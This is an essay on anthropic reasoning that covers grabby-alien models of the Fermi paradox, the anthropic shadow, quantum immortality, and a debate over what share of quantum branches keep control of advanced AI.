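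That independence is doubtful. It seems more natural to be uncertain separately about how many civilisations arise and how many of those expand, since the first question is mostly about biology and the second is about technology and choice. Two universes might each have a million civilisations close enough to have reached us, with one in a million expanding in the first universe and one in a billion in the second. The expected number of arrivals is then 1 in the first and 0.001 in the second. Kipping's weighting favours the first universe by 368 to 1, because its launch rate is 1,000 times as high. But both universes would produce the same number of observers if nobody expanded, and expansion removes 63% of them in the first and 0.1% in the second. If we count the observers directly, SIA favours the second universe by 2.7 to 1.

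So the half-full universe follows from SIA only if launch rates vary because civilisations are common or rare. If they vary because civilisations die out or choose to stay at home, SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations that never expand, which is Grace's late filter again. Kipping argues that SIA tacitly supports expansion, because without it SIA predicts a crowded universe and we see no one, though he accepts that other explanations are possible. Under SIA, a late filter explains the empty sky better than expansion does, because it doesn't remove any observers at our stage.

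### How many should we be able to see?

Light from an expanding civilisation travels ahead of it, so observers could see the civilisation before it reaches them. Olson calculates how many such civilisations SIA leads us to expect, if they alter their galaxies enough to be visible.

Let v be the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. For every launch whose *light* has had time to reach us, there is a v³ chance that the civilisation itself would have arrived too. We know that none has arrived. With credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude of the launch rate, SIA makes the expected number of arrivals average 1. The number we can see but haven't met is then

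**expected number visible = 1/v³ − 1**

and the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³. The history of planet formation and the details of cosmology drop out of both formulas. The last column below uses Olson's model of future planet formation and supposes that astronomers search the whole sky and find nothing.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Expected number visible | Chance that at least one is visible | Share of the universe that stays empty forever, after a search finds none |
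|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 88% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 49% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.6% |

Nobody has done such a search. One infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but most of the galaxies that Olson's formulas cover are much farther away. If a full search finds nothing, someone who accepts SIA should conclude that expansion is very fast or hard to see. She should still expect civilisations to fill most of the universe eventually, unless expansion is slow.

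The formulas also imply that if slow expanders filled half the universe and their expansion were visible, we should see many of them. At a tenth of light speed and one launch per million galaxies, an average of 0.69 expanders should have reached us, but about 690 should be visible. Kipping's model doesn't specify what a filled region looks like, so it avoids this problem if slow expansion is nearly invisible. If slow expansion is visible, an empty sky limits launches to roughly one per billion galaxies at any expansion speed, because visibility depends on how far the expanders' light has travelled.

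Olson is wary of his own result because SIA narrows a starting range of any width, even 10^122 orders of magnitude, to about three. He sees this as another form of the presumptuous philosopher's confidence and considers SIA the weakest part of the argument. His earlier estimates with SSA gave lower chances of seeing anyone, and they depended on how many civilisations will arise in the far future, which nobody knows.

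### Why are we so early?

The date at which humans appeared may be evidence about expanding civilisations even without SIA. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the hard-steps model, in which longer-lived planets are far more likely to produce intelligence. Most stars will far outlive the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of them should, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable longer than 50 billion years.

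Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took our early date as a sign that planets of long-lived stars are unsuitable for complex life. Hanson and colleagues instead propose that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly, will soon fill the universe. Any civilisation that finds itself in an empty region would then have to have appeared before that happens, which would make our date ordinary.

The model has three parameters, each estimated from a different observation. Earth's history suggests about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. If loud civilisations typically start around our date, that date gives the overall rate at which they appear. Their expansion speed must be high because we see none in our sky. Slow ones would already look large there, whereas fast ones tend to arrive soon after they become visible. On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to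 50% of the universe, and we would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, which don't expand, then the more quiet civilisations there are for each loud one, the lower the chance that a quiet one becomes loud. Hanson and colleagues find that this chance must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. Finding the remains of one would therefore be evidence that our own chance of expanding is low.

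The argument depends on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute, and on long-lived planets being habitable. It also depends on using SSA with civilisations that have not yet expanded as the reference class. Under SIA, our being early isn't puzzling, because later civilisations in other positions don't make ours any less likely to exist.

### The same universe under two rules

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) applies SIA to a prior with a median estimate that life arises on one planet in 10^100, with enormous uncertainty either way. If civilisations expand at 80% of light speed, those from about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets could have reached us by now. If a fraction f of planets produces an expanding civilisation, the chance that none has arrived is (1 − f) raised to that number, which is practically an exponential like Kipping's.

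Without SIA, the absence of arrivals rules out values of f above about 10^-15 but barely counts against those below 10^-20, so life is probably very rare. With SIA, the median becomes 3.9 × 10^-17. Multiplying this by the number of planets gives about 0.68 expected arrivals, almost exactly Kipping's half-filling point. Both results come from the same curve, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

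Finnveden then simulates the future. Averaged over the values SIA allows, intelligence from Earth would be the first to reach only 5% of the space it could travel to. Other civilisations would eventually take 64% of that 5% if Earth's did not. In a comment, Shulman doubts the exact numbers but accepts the rough size of the estimate. Finnveden has little confidence in the value of f, but more confidence that others would occupy a large part of the universe without us.

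This conclusion relies on Finnveden's assumption about the late filter, that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. He acknowledges that SIA would otherwise put a lot of weight on much smaller shares, but leaves these out because our actions could hardly affect the distant future if almost nobody can expand. That practical reason for excluding smaller shares doesn't make them less likely.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the most detailed comparison. "Grabby" is Hanson's name for the loud civilisations in his model. Cook varies eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, the share of civilisations that expand and how fast they do so. He starts from three sets of assumptions, from optimistic to pessimistic about life, and updates each on our date,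 our planet and the absence of visible expanders.

Under SIA, the credence that we are alone in the observable universe falls below 0.1% on all three sets. Under SSA with a reference class of civilisations that have not expanded, it is 64%, 85% or 92%, depending on the set. Adding the inhabitants of expanding civilisations to the class raises these figures to 68%, 89% and 95%. The choice of rule matters far more here than the starting assumptions about biology.

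Cook's SSA result contradicts that of Hanson and colleagues, although both use the same reference class. They differ largely because they explain our early date differently. Cook allows that planets of long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, and SSA shifts credence towards that explanation, so no deadline is needed to explain why we are early. If he assumes that such planets are habitable, SSA also favours expanding civilisations in our future. Cook also thinks the original analysis may contain an error, but Hanson disputes this in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Better knowledge of red dwarf planets might narrow the gap between the two SSA results, but it wouldn't reconcile SSA with SIA.

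Cook describes one universe that fits the evidence well under both rules. Expanding civilisations already control 22% of it and travel at 80% of light speed, and about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. In that universe, we would typically wait 1.5 billion years before we could see an expanding civilisation, and the chance of their light first reaching us in the next century is one in 20 million. Seeing none for another century would therefore hardly be evidence against this scenario.

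| Model | Main inputs | Estimate | Effect of SSA or SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipping | Launch rate, speed, earliest launch date | Half of galaxies filled after one launch per million galaxies at a tenth of light speed, or per billion near light speed | SSA says little about the rate; SIA weight peaks at 63% filled |
| Olson | Speed, planet formation over time, launch rate spread over orders of magnitude | Chance of 1 − v³ that an expander is visible | Uses SIA; SSA gives lower chances and needs a model of the far future |
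| Hanson and colleagues | About six hard steps, our date, no visible expanders | 40% to 50% of the universe filled; a meeting in 200 million to 2 billion years | Uses SSA implicitly, over civilisations that have not expanded |
| Finnveden | Planet formation, 80% of light speed, at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands | One expander per 2.6 × 10^16 planets; we arrive first at 5% of reachable space | Uses SIA; under SSA, life is probably very rare |
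| Cook | Eight quantities, at least 1% of civilisations expand | Credence that we are alone in the observable universe | Below 0.1% under SIA; 64% to 95% under SSA |

### Is the empty sky surprising at all?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of visible civilisations seems paradoxical only to people who are overconfident about the origins of life and intelligence. The usual method multiplies a best guess for each step and gets a large number of civilisations. But the plausible values for some steps span dozens of orders of magnitude, and a single estimate leaves out that uncertainty.

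For example, suppose we give equal credence to there being a million expanding civilisations within reach and to the expected number being one-millionth. The chance of an empty sky is then about 50%, so an empty sky should not surprise us, even though the average number of civilisations is half a million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace the best guesses with ranges drawn from the scientific literature and find a substantial chance that we are alone, even when the ranges are optimistic. By Cook's account, their starting distribution gives 38% credence to fewer than one civilisation existing in the observable universe today. Seeing no one then raises the credence that life is rare and that the filter is behind us.

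This answers the paradox for anyone who draws no special conclusion from our existence. SIA reverses the conclusion that life is rare, but it doesn't bring the paradox back if expansion is fast. At 80% of light speed, Olson's formula gives a 51% chance of seeing nobody. Supporters and opponents of SIA can therefore agree that the silence is unsurprising and still expect very different things beyond the region we can see.

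### Who is doing the expanding?

None of these models needs to know whether a civilisation kept control of its AI. As Grace's objection to an AI filter implied, an AI that displaces its makers could expand too, and Olson argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. The share of civilisations that expand is

**(share that keep control × their chance of expanding) + (share that AI replaces × its chance of expanding)**

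and the chance of an empty sky depends only on this sum, if both kinds of expansion travel at the same speed and are equally visible.

We could learn about the ratio only if we knew that one kind expands more often. In worlds A and B, 90% and 1% of civilisations keep control. If AI replaces all the others, and we spread our credence about the number of civilisations evenly over orders of magnitude, SIA favours each world in inverse proportion to the share of its civilisations that expand. This is because when a smaller share expands, more civilisations can reach our stage before they run out of room.

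| Who expands | Share that expands in A | In B | Odds between A and B | Chance that we keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | Even | 45.5% |
| Every AI, but only a tenth of civilisations that keep control | 19% | 99.1% | 5.2 to 1 for A | 76% |
| Every civilisation that keeps control, but only a tenth of AIs | 91% | 10.9% | 8.3 to 1 for B | 10.5% |

Without SIA, the odds would move less, because very low launch rates fit an empty sky in either world. But the same evidence can cut the plausible range for the total launch rate by dozens of orders of magnitude. An empty sky therefore constrains the total far better than the ratio, and even which way it shifts the ratio depends on who we assume is more inclined to expand.

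Expanding civilisations could also differ in how visible they are. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without the galaxy-sized energy use that astronomers look for, so not seeing expansion fronts is weaker evidence against them. It suggests searching for alien artefacts nearby, for instance in images of the Moon. If quiet machines still prevented new civilisations from arising, our existence would limit how common those machines could be, as in Kipping's model. If they left inhabited planets alone, we could learn little from our existence or the empty sky about how often AI replaces its makers.

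## Does humanity's survival show how safe histories like ours are?

An empty sky is evidence about other civilisations, and we also have the record of our own past. Our ancestors lived through asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. That may not show that such dangers rarely end a history like ours, because every civilisation that looks into its past will find that it survived, however many others did not.

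### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the observed frequency of past disasters understates some risks. Geologists can count the craters that asteroids left, but they can't find a crater from an impact that would have prevented geologists from existing. The "shadow" is this missing part of the record. For example, nobody will ever discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit Earth in the last million years, whether such asteroids are common or rare.

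In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of happening in some past period, and humans have a chance Q of surviving it. Someone who knows only that humans exist today should then give this credence to its having happened:

**PQ / (1 − P + PQ)**

Ćirković and colleagues consider an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive 74,000 years ago. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the formula gives 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what we would infer from the record. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, the formula gives zero whatever P is. They conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

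The anthropic shadow matters most for dangers whose rates we estimate from Earth's own record, such as supervolcanoes. It hardly affects the estimated chance that a black hole will hit Earth, because that estimate comes from what astronomers know about nearby stars. Asteroids fall in between, since telescopes can now search for them directly.

### Five dangers

Suppose every planet like ours faces five dangers before it reaches our stage. Each danger has a 50% chance of being fatal on one hypothesis and a 1% chance on the other. We start with equal credence in the two. Out of every 1,000 planets, about 31 survive all five dangers on the first hypothesis and 951 on the second.

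SIA weights the hypotheses by these numbers of survivors, so the credence in the safer hypothesis rises to 951/982, or about 97%. This assumes that the same number of planets face the dangers under both hypotheses. A sixth danger of the same kind would then have a 2.6% chance of killing us.

Under SSA, with observers at our stage as the reference class, everyone in the class has survived five dangers. If the universe has enough planets that some would survive under either hypothesis, our survival doesn't favor either one, and the credence stays at 50%. The chance that a sixth danger would kill us is then 25.5%, about ten times as high.

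FIC, with the same reference class, shows how much depends on the number of planets:

| Planets that face the dangers | Chance that any survives, dangers 50% fatal | Chance that any survives, dangers 1% fatal | Credence in the safer hypothesis, FIC | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 95.1% | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 27% | practically 100% | 79% | 97% |
| 100 | 96% | practically 100% | 51% | 97% |
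| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 50% | 97% |

If Earth is the only such planet, the two rules agree that survival is strong evidence of safety.

### Is the shadow a mistake?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that it makes the record misleading. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a man called Jack, who belongs to the latest of many generations. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with an unknown chance P, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. The chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

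**(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k**

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it can't favour one value of P over another. Jack should therefore estimate P from the observed frequency, as he would estimate the bias of a coin. Ćirković and colleagues' general formula for a series of disasters contains the same separate factor.

To see why the 5.5 disappears, suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods and is undecided between P = 1/11 and P = 1/2, with Q = 1/10. Life's survival through all 22 periods favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have killed everyone. Given that life survived, finding only two eruptions favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1, since survivors of frequent eruptions will usually have had unusually few. Together, these give odds of about 5,150 to 1 for 1/11, exactly the same as if eruptions were harmless. Thomas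 argues that believers in the shadow take the second step but neglect the first. He compares this to trusting a negative medical test without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease.

One could object that Jack, unlike someone tossing a coin, couldn't have observed the other outcome. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. She could have found that an eruption had ended life on Earth, so her estimate has no anthropic shadow. But Jack and Jill can share all their information about both planets, and then they differ only in that he is Jack and she is Jill. It is hard to see how that could bear on the risk of eruptions. Jill plays the same part as the hermit who watched a civilisation reach our stage.

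This argument requires Jack and Jill to match their credences to known chances, even when those chances affect how many people will exist. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, defends a principle of this kind for people who already know who and where they are. The principle implies 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and blocks the doomsday argument. Someone who prefers SSA can reject it.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion using a hypothetical planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People under a blue sky will, on average, have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. Yet once they have counted the catastrophes, the sky's colour gives them no further evidence about that rate. The post also describes two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks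 one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Her survival is evidence that she has the safer gun, since players who keep their gun for a second round have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for those who switch.

In a comment, Jonas Moss replied that we must treat our survival as given, since we could never have observed anything else. The gun example helped change his mind, and he withdrew the argument.

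A better reply is that many planets face the same dangers, so survival somewhere is certain. SSA with the narrow class then removes the first of Jack's two steps. With only the second left, he should favour a P of 1/2 by 15 to 1, and the full shadow returns. The two guns don't refute this version, because each player's gun is chosen separately in that case. Suppose instead that one coin toss gives the same kind of gun to a million players. If all the survivors of the first round keep their guns, either 1 or 998,001 of them live through the second. If they all switch, 999 live in either case. Keeping the gun saves far more people on average, but a player who gives equal credence to the two guns after the first round sees no reason to keep hers rather than switch.

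This version depends on a narrow reference class. *Against Anthropic Shadow* points out that the class must contain only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do, and nobody knows how to define that point for aliens. If the class also includes everyone who lived earlier on the same planets, and populations were equal before, between and after the five dangers, credence in the safer hypothesis rises from 50% to 91%. If it includes future people as well, the doomsday argument shifts credence in the other direction. The narrow class looks less arbitrary for dangers that struck before any observers existed, such as the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, because there are no earlier people to include.

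On balance, the critics have the better argument. The two hypotheses about danger differ in what share of planets reach our stage, and the hermit's reasoning supports SIA in cases of this kind.

### How dangerous can nature be?

Some estimates remain valid even if the anthropic shadow is real. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that could have been different without killing us. If some process often turned planets into black holes, for example, it should have done so to one of our neighbours, and the orbits in our solar system show that it hasn't.

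This approach fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the decay would spread at the speed of light and kill us at the moment we could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation instead. They assume that a region of space escapes decay for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until decay. If τ is short, most observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they conclude that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

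In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected to an earlier version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so Earth's formation date is no evidence about that rate. The argument works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming later, as vacuum decay would. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes, and their revised version uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

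Tegmark and Bostrom also argue that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators would, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Kent replies that on cautious assumptions the evidence supports a factor of only 10. He also disputes that a yearly risk of one in a trillion is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

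*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have existed to limit how high the extinction rate could be. If the annual extinction rate is μ, a species lasts at least t years with probability e^(−μt), so a high rate would make humans surviving this long very unlikely. The table gives the annual rates at which surviving this long would be a tenth, or a millionth, as likely as at a rate of one in 100 million.

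| Start of the record | Length in years | A tenth as likely | A millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, older estimate | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, newer fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These bounds cover all natural dangers together, including ones that nobody has thought of.

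The shadow could weaken these bounds if a species needs a long time to become able to study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore recalculate the bounds for species that have reached that point. If the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the 200,000-year bounds weaken by less than a factor of two, even if the ability typically takes billions of years to arise. The reason resembles Hanson's example of the locks. Suppose extinction usually comes within 1,000 years and the ability usually takes a million. The rare species that acquire the ability before going extinct will typically look back on a history of about 1,000 years. Our own history of at least 200,000 years is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate.

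The bias is severe only if the ability takes an almost fixed time to develop, with no chance of arriving early. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record are evidence about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible, because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some luck.

Thomas thinks neither group needed a correction, because surviving long enough to become an observer is itself evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original bounds on human extinction and, for vacuum decay, raises the 95% bound on τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. The disagreement about the anthropic shadow makes little practical difference here, since natural extinction in the next century looks unlikely on either side's figures.

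Neither set of bounds covers new dangers that humans create. Two hundred thousand years without extinction is no evidence about engineered diseases or advanced AI, because our ancestors faced neither.

### Quantum immortality

Some people think that if Everett's many-worlds interpretation is right, we can expect to survive new dangers too. Suppose a device kills a physicist instantly unless a quantum measurement gives one particular result. She lives on some branches and experiences nothing on the others. Believers in quantum immortality conclude that she should be certain of surviving, because she can only find herself alive.

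According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Max Tegmark accepts this conclusion, while Carroll, Papineau and Wallace reject it. They think surviving only on branches with 1% of the weight should frighten the physicist as much as a 1% chance of survival would.

If she survives, she might take this as evidence for many-worlds, since that theory made it certain that someone would survive. Papineau answers that she has learned not just that someone survived but that she herself did, which was no more likely on many-worlds.

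*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares Papineau's reply with an argument by the philosopher Roger White. Many physicists explain why the constants of nature suit life by proposing many universes with different constants. White objects that other universes don't make *this* one any more likely to suit life. Papineau's reply has the same structure, so anyone who uses it should apparently give up the many-universes explanation, to which all three opponents have shown some sympathy. The reply also seems to require a deep fact about which later person is really "me". That requirement fits badly with a theory that is attractive because it adds nothing to the quantum state.

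Weighting observers by their branches may avoid the second drawback, because it leaves the odds between many-worlds and a single random world unchanged even if there is no deep fact about identity. The first drawback partly remains, because branches with different constants would no longer help explain why ours suit life.

The paper also argues that anyone who denies that the physicist should *expect* to survive must accept deep facts about identity, accept objective facts about value, or admit that the question has no true answer. It concedes that the denial is tenable and that some Everettians won't mind these commitments. Its argument concerns idealised cases in which death follows the branching at once, but in most real disasters people have time to learn that they are on a bad branch.

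### What should someone who expects AI doom infer?

Turchin and Miller (2025) consider someone who believes in quantum immortality and thinks humanity will need extreme luck to survive AI. They ask what she should expect to cause her survival, and argue that simple Bayesian reasoning can't give a satisfactory answer.

Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality* illustrates the problem with a guess about the tenth digit of π. Someone guesses the digit and arranges to be killed in her sleep unless the guess is right, which has a 10% chance, or seven quantum coins all land heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance. If she wakes, she should be about 93% confident that she guessed correctly. But if she is certain that she will wake, she can predict this before going to sleep, so apparently she should already be 93% confident just because she made the arrangement.

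A believer can avoid this by following each path separately. There is a 90% chance that the guess is wrong, but if it is, she will still wake on the branch where all the coins land heads. On this view, she should expect to survive because of the coins. Miller and Turchin argue that this view has its own problem, because it makes her chances depend on the order in which branches or copies arise and not only on which ones exist.

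Falling branch weight can resolve the puzzle more simply. Miller and Turchin themselves note that a person's measure, or branch weight, declines when her timeline splits. She wakes on all of the weight if the guess is right, but on only 1/128 of it if the guess is wrong. Before going to sleep, she should give the guess a 10% credence and expect about a 10.7% chance of waking. If she wakes, 93% is the correct credence in the guess. The puzzle arises only if she ignores the lost weight and treats waking as certain.

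The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose someone is 10% confident that AI is safe, and thinks that otherwise humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving by luck. If she is alive afterwards, she should be about 93% confident that AI was safe. But this doesn't make AI any safer today. Miller and Turchin suggest that such estimates could matter for investments, since an investor profits in the long run only if humanity survives. That is a good reason to plan for the worlds in which we survive, whether or not quantum immortality is true.

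Miller and Turchin also propose a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help us survive are already more likely to appear in our history. Their examples include chip shortages and a rising risk of war over Taiwan, both of which could slow AI development. Suppose a chip shortage occurs in branches with 10% of the total weight and raises the chance of survival there from 10% to 20%. Among later survivors, 18% by weight will remember a shortage. But only 10% of people alive now, by weight, see one, because this group also includes those who will die. Miller and Turchin admit that they haven't shown how later survival could affect what we should expect to see today.

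Karlin applies the idea to world politics in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), on the grounds that only surviving worlds can remember or simulate their past. A commenter called this a belief in magic under a new name. Simulations would at least provide a mechanism, by adding observers with experiences like ours to surviving histories. But they would greatly change what we should expect to see only if most people with our experiences are simulated.

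## What share of the branches ahead of us keep control of advanced AI?

Humanity's past survival is no guide to how advanced AI will turn out, so suppose someone looks instead at the present state of AI research and politics and arrives at a 20% credence that we will keep control. Even if Everett was right, her credence doesn't imply that we keep control in 20% of the branches ahead of us.

Let s be the branch share, counted from the present moment: of all the Born weight on the branches ahead of us, the part on which our civilisation keeps control. Nobody knows s, so her forecast is an average over its possible values, like the 45.5% for worlds A and B:

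**chance that we keep control = sum of (credence that the share is s) × s**

Very different beliefs about s can lead to the same 20%:

| Belief about the branch share | Chance that we keep control | Expected share, if we keep control | Expected share, if we lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% with credence 0.4, otherwise 0 | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 99.9% with credence 0.2, otherwise 0.1% | 20% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

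The last two columns differ because what happens to us is evidence about the share. In the first row, a person who sees her civilisation lose control can still conclude that branches with a fifth of the weight kept it. In the last row, either the share was 99.9% and her civilisation was very unlucky, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or the share was 0.1%, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.999 = 0.7992. The second is about 4,000 times as probable, so almost every other branch has probably lost control too.

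Which row is closest to the truth depends on what we are uncertain about. A programmer may be 50% confident that her program will print the right answer, but the program either has a bug or doesn't, so it will print the same number on practically every branch. By contrast, a radioactive atom with an even chance of decaying in the next hour will decay on branches that carry half the total weight.

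Even the buggy program prints the right answer on some branches. If that takes 200 stray hardware errors at once, each with a probability of one in a trillion, those branches have a weight of 10^-2400. Likewise, our civilisation almost certainly keeps control of AI on *some* branch. But the share of such branches could be arbitrarily small, so their existence gives us no reason for hope.

### Seventy-five coincidences

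The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks that our situation resembles the last row of the table. The dispute began under his essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where a reader asked about neighbouring branches on which humanity solves alignment (making AI pursue what its makers want). The reader suggested that, unless alignment is impossible, those branches should have roughly as much weight as the ones that fail. David Matolcsi quotes and disputes Soares's answer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and the two continued the argument in the comments.

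Soares answered that a 20% chance of success isn't the same as success on 20% of branches, and that present conditions have probably settled the outcome already, though we can't tell which way. He later gave the example of two hypotheses about computer science, one on which alignment is easy enough for civilisation to bumble through and one on which civilisation is nowhere near able to solve it. We can give each a credence of 50%, but chance events over the next few years won't change which one is true.

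If the second hypothesis is true, success would take a series of lucky coincidences, and each one with even odds would halve the share of branches that succeed. If success takes 75 such coincidences, that share is 2^-75, or about 3 in 10^23.

Soares took the number 75 from astronomy. One star system is about 2^-75 of the matter that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. Matolcsi had proposed that humans on successful branches should pay AIs on the others to spare the people there. If the successful branches had a share of 2^-75, their inhabitants could pay about one star for each failed branch by giving away everything they owned. With a smaller share, they couldn't pay even that. Soares later wrote that he hadn't meant 2^-75 as an estimate of the share. He guessed that the true share is far smaller, at least for branches that separate from ours so late that the people on them would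 count as the same people.

He starts with a population that is nowhere close to solving alignment. As a very rough rule, he suggested that rescuing it would take as many coincidences as the bits needed to write down the part of the solution those people don't already know. If that part takes 1,000 bits, luck would supply it in branches with about 2^-1000 of the total weight.

This rule probably requires too much luck, because coincidences could supply a person who finds the solution, or a delay that gives others time to find it, rather than the solution itself. There may also be many lucky routes, and their weights add up. A million separate routes of 75 coincidences each would give a share of about 3 in 10^17, a million times the original figure.

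The 2^-75 figure also applies only if the bad hypothesis is true. Someone who is 80% confident in that hypothesis, and almost sure of success if it is false, would still put the chance of keeping control at about 20%.

### Births, illnesses and politics

Matolcsi doubted that events had settled the outcome so firmly, even over five years. For example, a nuclear strike on Taiwan might halt chip development, and many other events could affect alignment without changing any fact about computer science.

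Chance also affects who is available to do the work. The jostling of molecules affects which sperm reaches an egg and how DNA is shuffled when eggs and sperm form. That jostling is partly quantum, so slightly different events would have produced different people. Matolcsi also pointed to illnesses, deaths and career-ending scandals, and thought that someone important to the field has at least a 0.1% chance of suffering one of these in any year.

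Matolcsi turned this into an argument about the value of Soares's own work. A year from now, the luckiest tenth of branches might contain a hundredth of a year more useful work than a typical branch, because fewer people fell ill. If 2^-75 of all branches keep control of advanced AI, then at most 10 × 2^-75 of the luckiest tenth do. A hundredth of a year's work therefore adds at most about 10 × 2^-75 to the share, and a full year at most about 1,000 × 2^-75, or 3 in 10^20. Matolcsi's own limit, 2^-62, is a little looser. He allowed that work with so small an effect could still be worth doing, because the stakes are astronomical. But if the share were 2^-100, he thought Soares would do more good by working on malaria.

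Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave a version that goes further back. He guessed that Soares was 35, so a single even-odds quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone as useful as Soares would exist. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if Soares's work reduced the chance of an AI takeover by much less than one in 10 billion. If such a person reduces it by that much, the share of branches that keep control of AI is at least one in 10 billion higher in the half, by weight, where the event went well than in the other half. The average share over both halves must then be at least one in 20 billion, or about two trillion times 2^-75. Greenblatt's rounded figure was one in 10 billion.

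The argument also works if it starts ten years ago. Suppose ten even-odds events all go well, sparing Soares an illness and giving him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it is worth about one in 10 trillion. Only 1 in 1,024 of the branches, by weight, has that luck, so the share that keeps control is at least one in 10^16, still more than three million times 2^-75.

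Soares replied that someone in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether it would survive would have no reason to stop trying to save it. This is right, since every step of a program matters to the result, even if no branch with significant weight skips one. But it doesn't fully answer Matolcsi and Greenblatt, because some branches do lack a given researcher. If the researcher makes a difference, the share of those branches that keep control of advanced AI must differ from the share among branches that have the researcher.

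The weak point in their argument is the estimate of one in 10 billion, which averages over facts we don't know. Suppose that in 1% of the worlds we consider possible, the outcome is so finely balanced that a person like Soares raises the share by one in 100 million. In the other 99%, alignment is so hard or so easy that he makes almost no difference. His average effect is still one in 10 billion, but in the worlds where alignment is too hard, the share could be 2^-75 or far less. Greenblatt called his own argument "a bit messy" for this reason. He had averaged over facts that would make Soares more or less helpful, when he needed the effect across the branches of a single world.

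The argument therefore sets a lower limit on the *average* share, whereas Soares's claim was about the share in worlds that are heading for failure. Nobody had disputed the limit on the average. The average share equals the chance of success, so anyone who gives success even a 1% credence already puts it far above one in 10 billion.

Matolcsi's example of Taiwan suggests a better argument, because it doesn't depend on how much any one person matters. Soares agreed that chance can replace much of the population over several decades, and that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began 50 years before the end. Suppose that in a world heading for failure, some accident has a one-in-a-million chance of delaying advanced AI by 50 years, and that one in a billion of the resulting histories then succeeds. The share of histories that succeed this way is one in 10^15, about 40 million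 times 2^-75. These numbers are invented, but one of them would have to be many orders of magnitude smaller to bring the share down to 2^-75.

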